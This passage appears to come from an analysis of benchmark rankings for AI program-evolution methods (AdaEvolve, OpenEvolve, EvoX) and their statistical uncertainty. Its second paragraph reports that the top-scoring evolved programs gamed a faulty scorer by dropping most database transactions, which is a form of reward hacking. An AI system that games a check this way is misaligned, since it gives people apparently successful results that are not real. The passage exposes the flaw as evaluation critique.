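The forty-run ranking is uncertain because, with only 40 runs available, each score in the last column comes from a single best run. Another 40 runs might put a different method first. Oved and colleagues estimate how often smaller experiments would give a different result from the full one, but they assume the full experiment's ranking is correct. They also set budgets by the number of proposed programs rather than by model calls, so a method that makes extra calls for each proposal has an advantage.

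More runs also exposed a faulty scorer. In a task about scheduling 100 database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times the best result of either competitor. It had scheduled only one transaction, but the scorer did not check for missing ones. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, had also dropped about 45 transactions from one of its three workloads. EvoX's best program scored lowest, at 4,386, but was the only one of the three that scheduled every transaction, so EvoX might have come first with a correct scorer.
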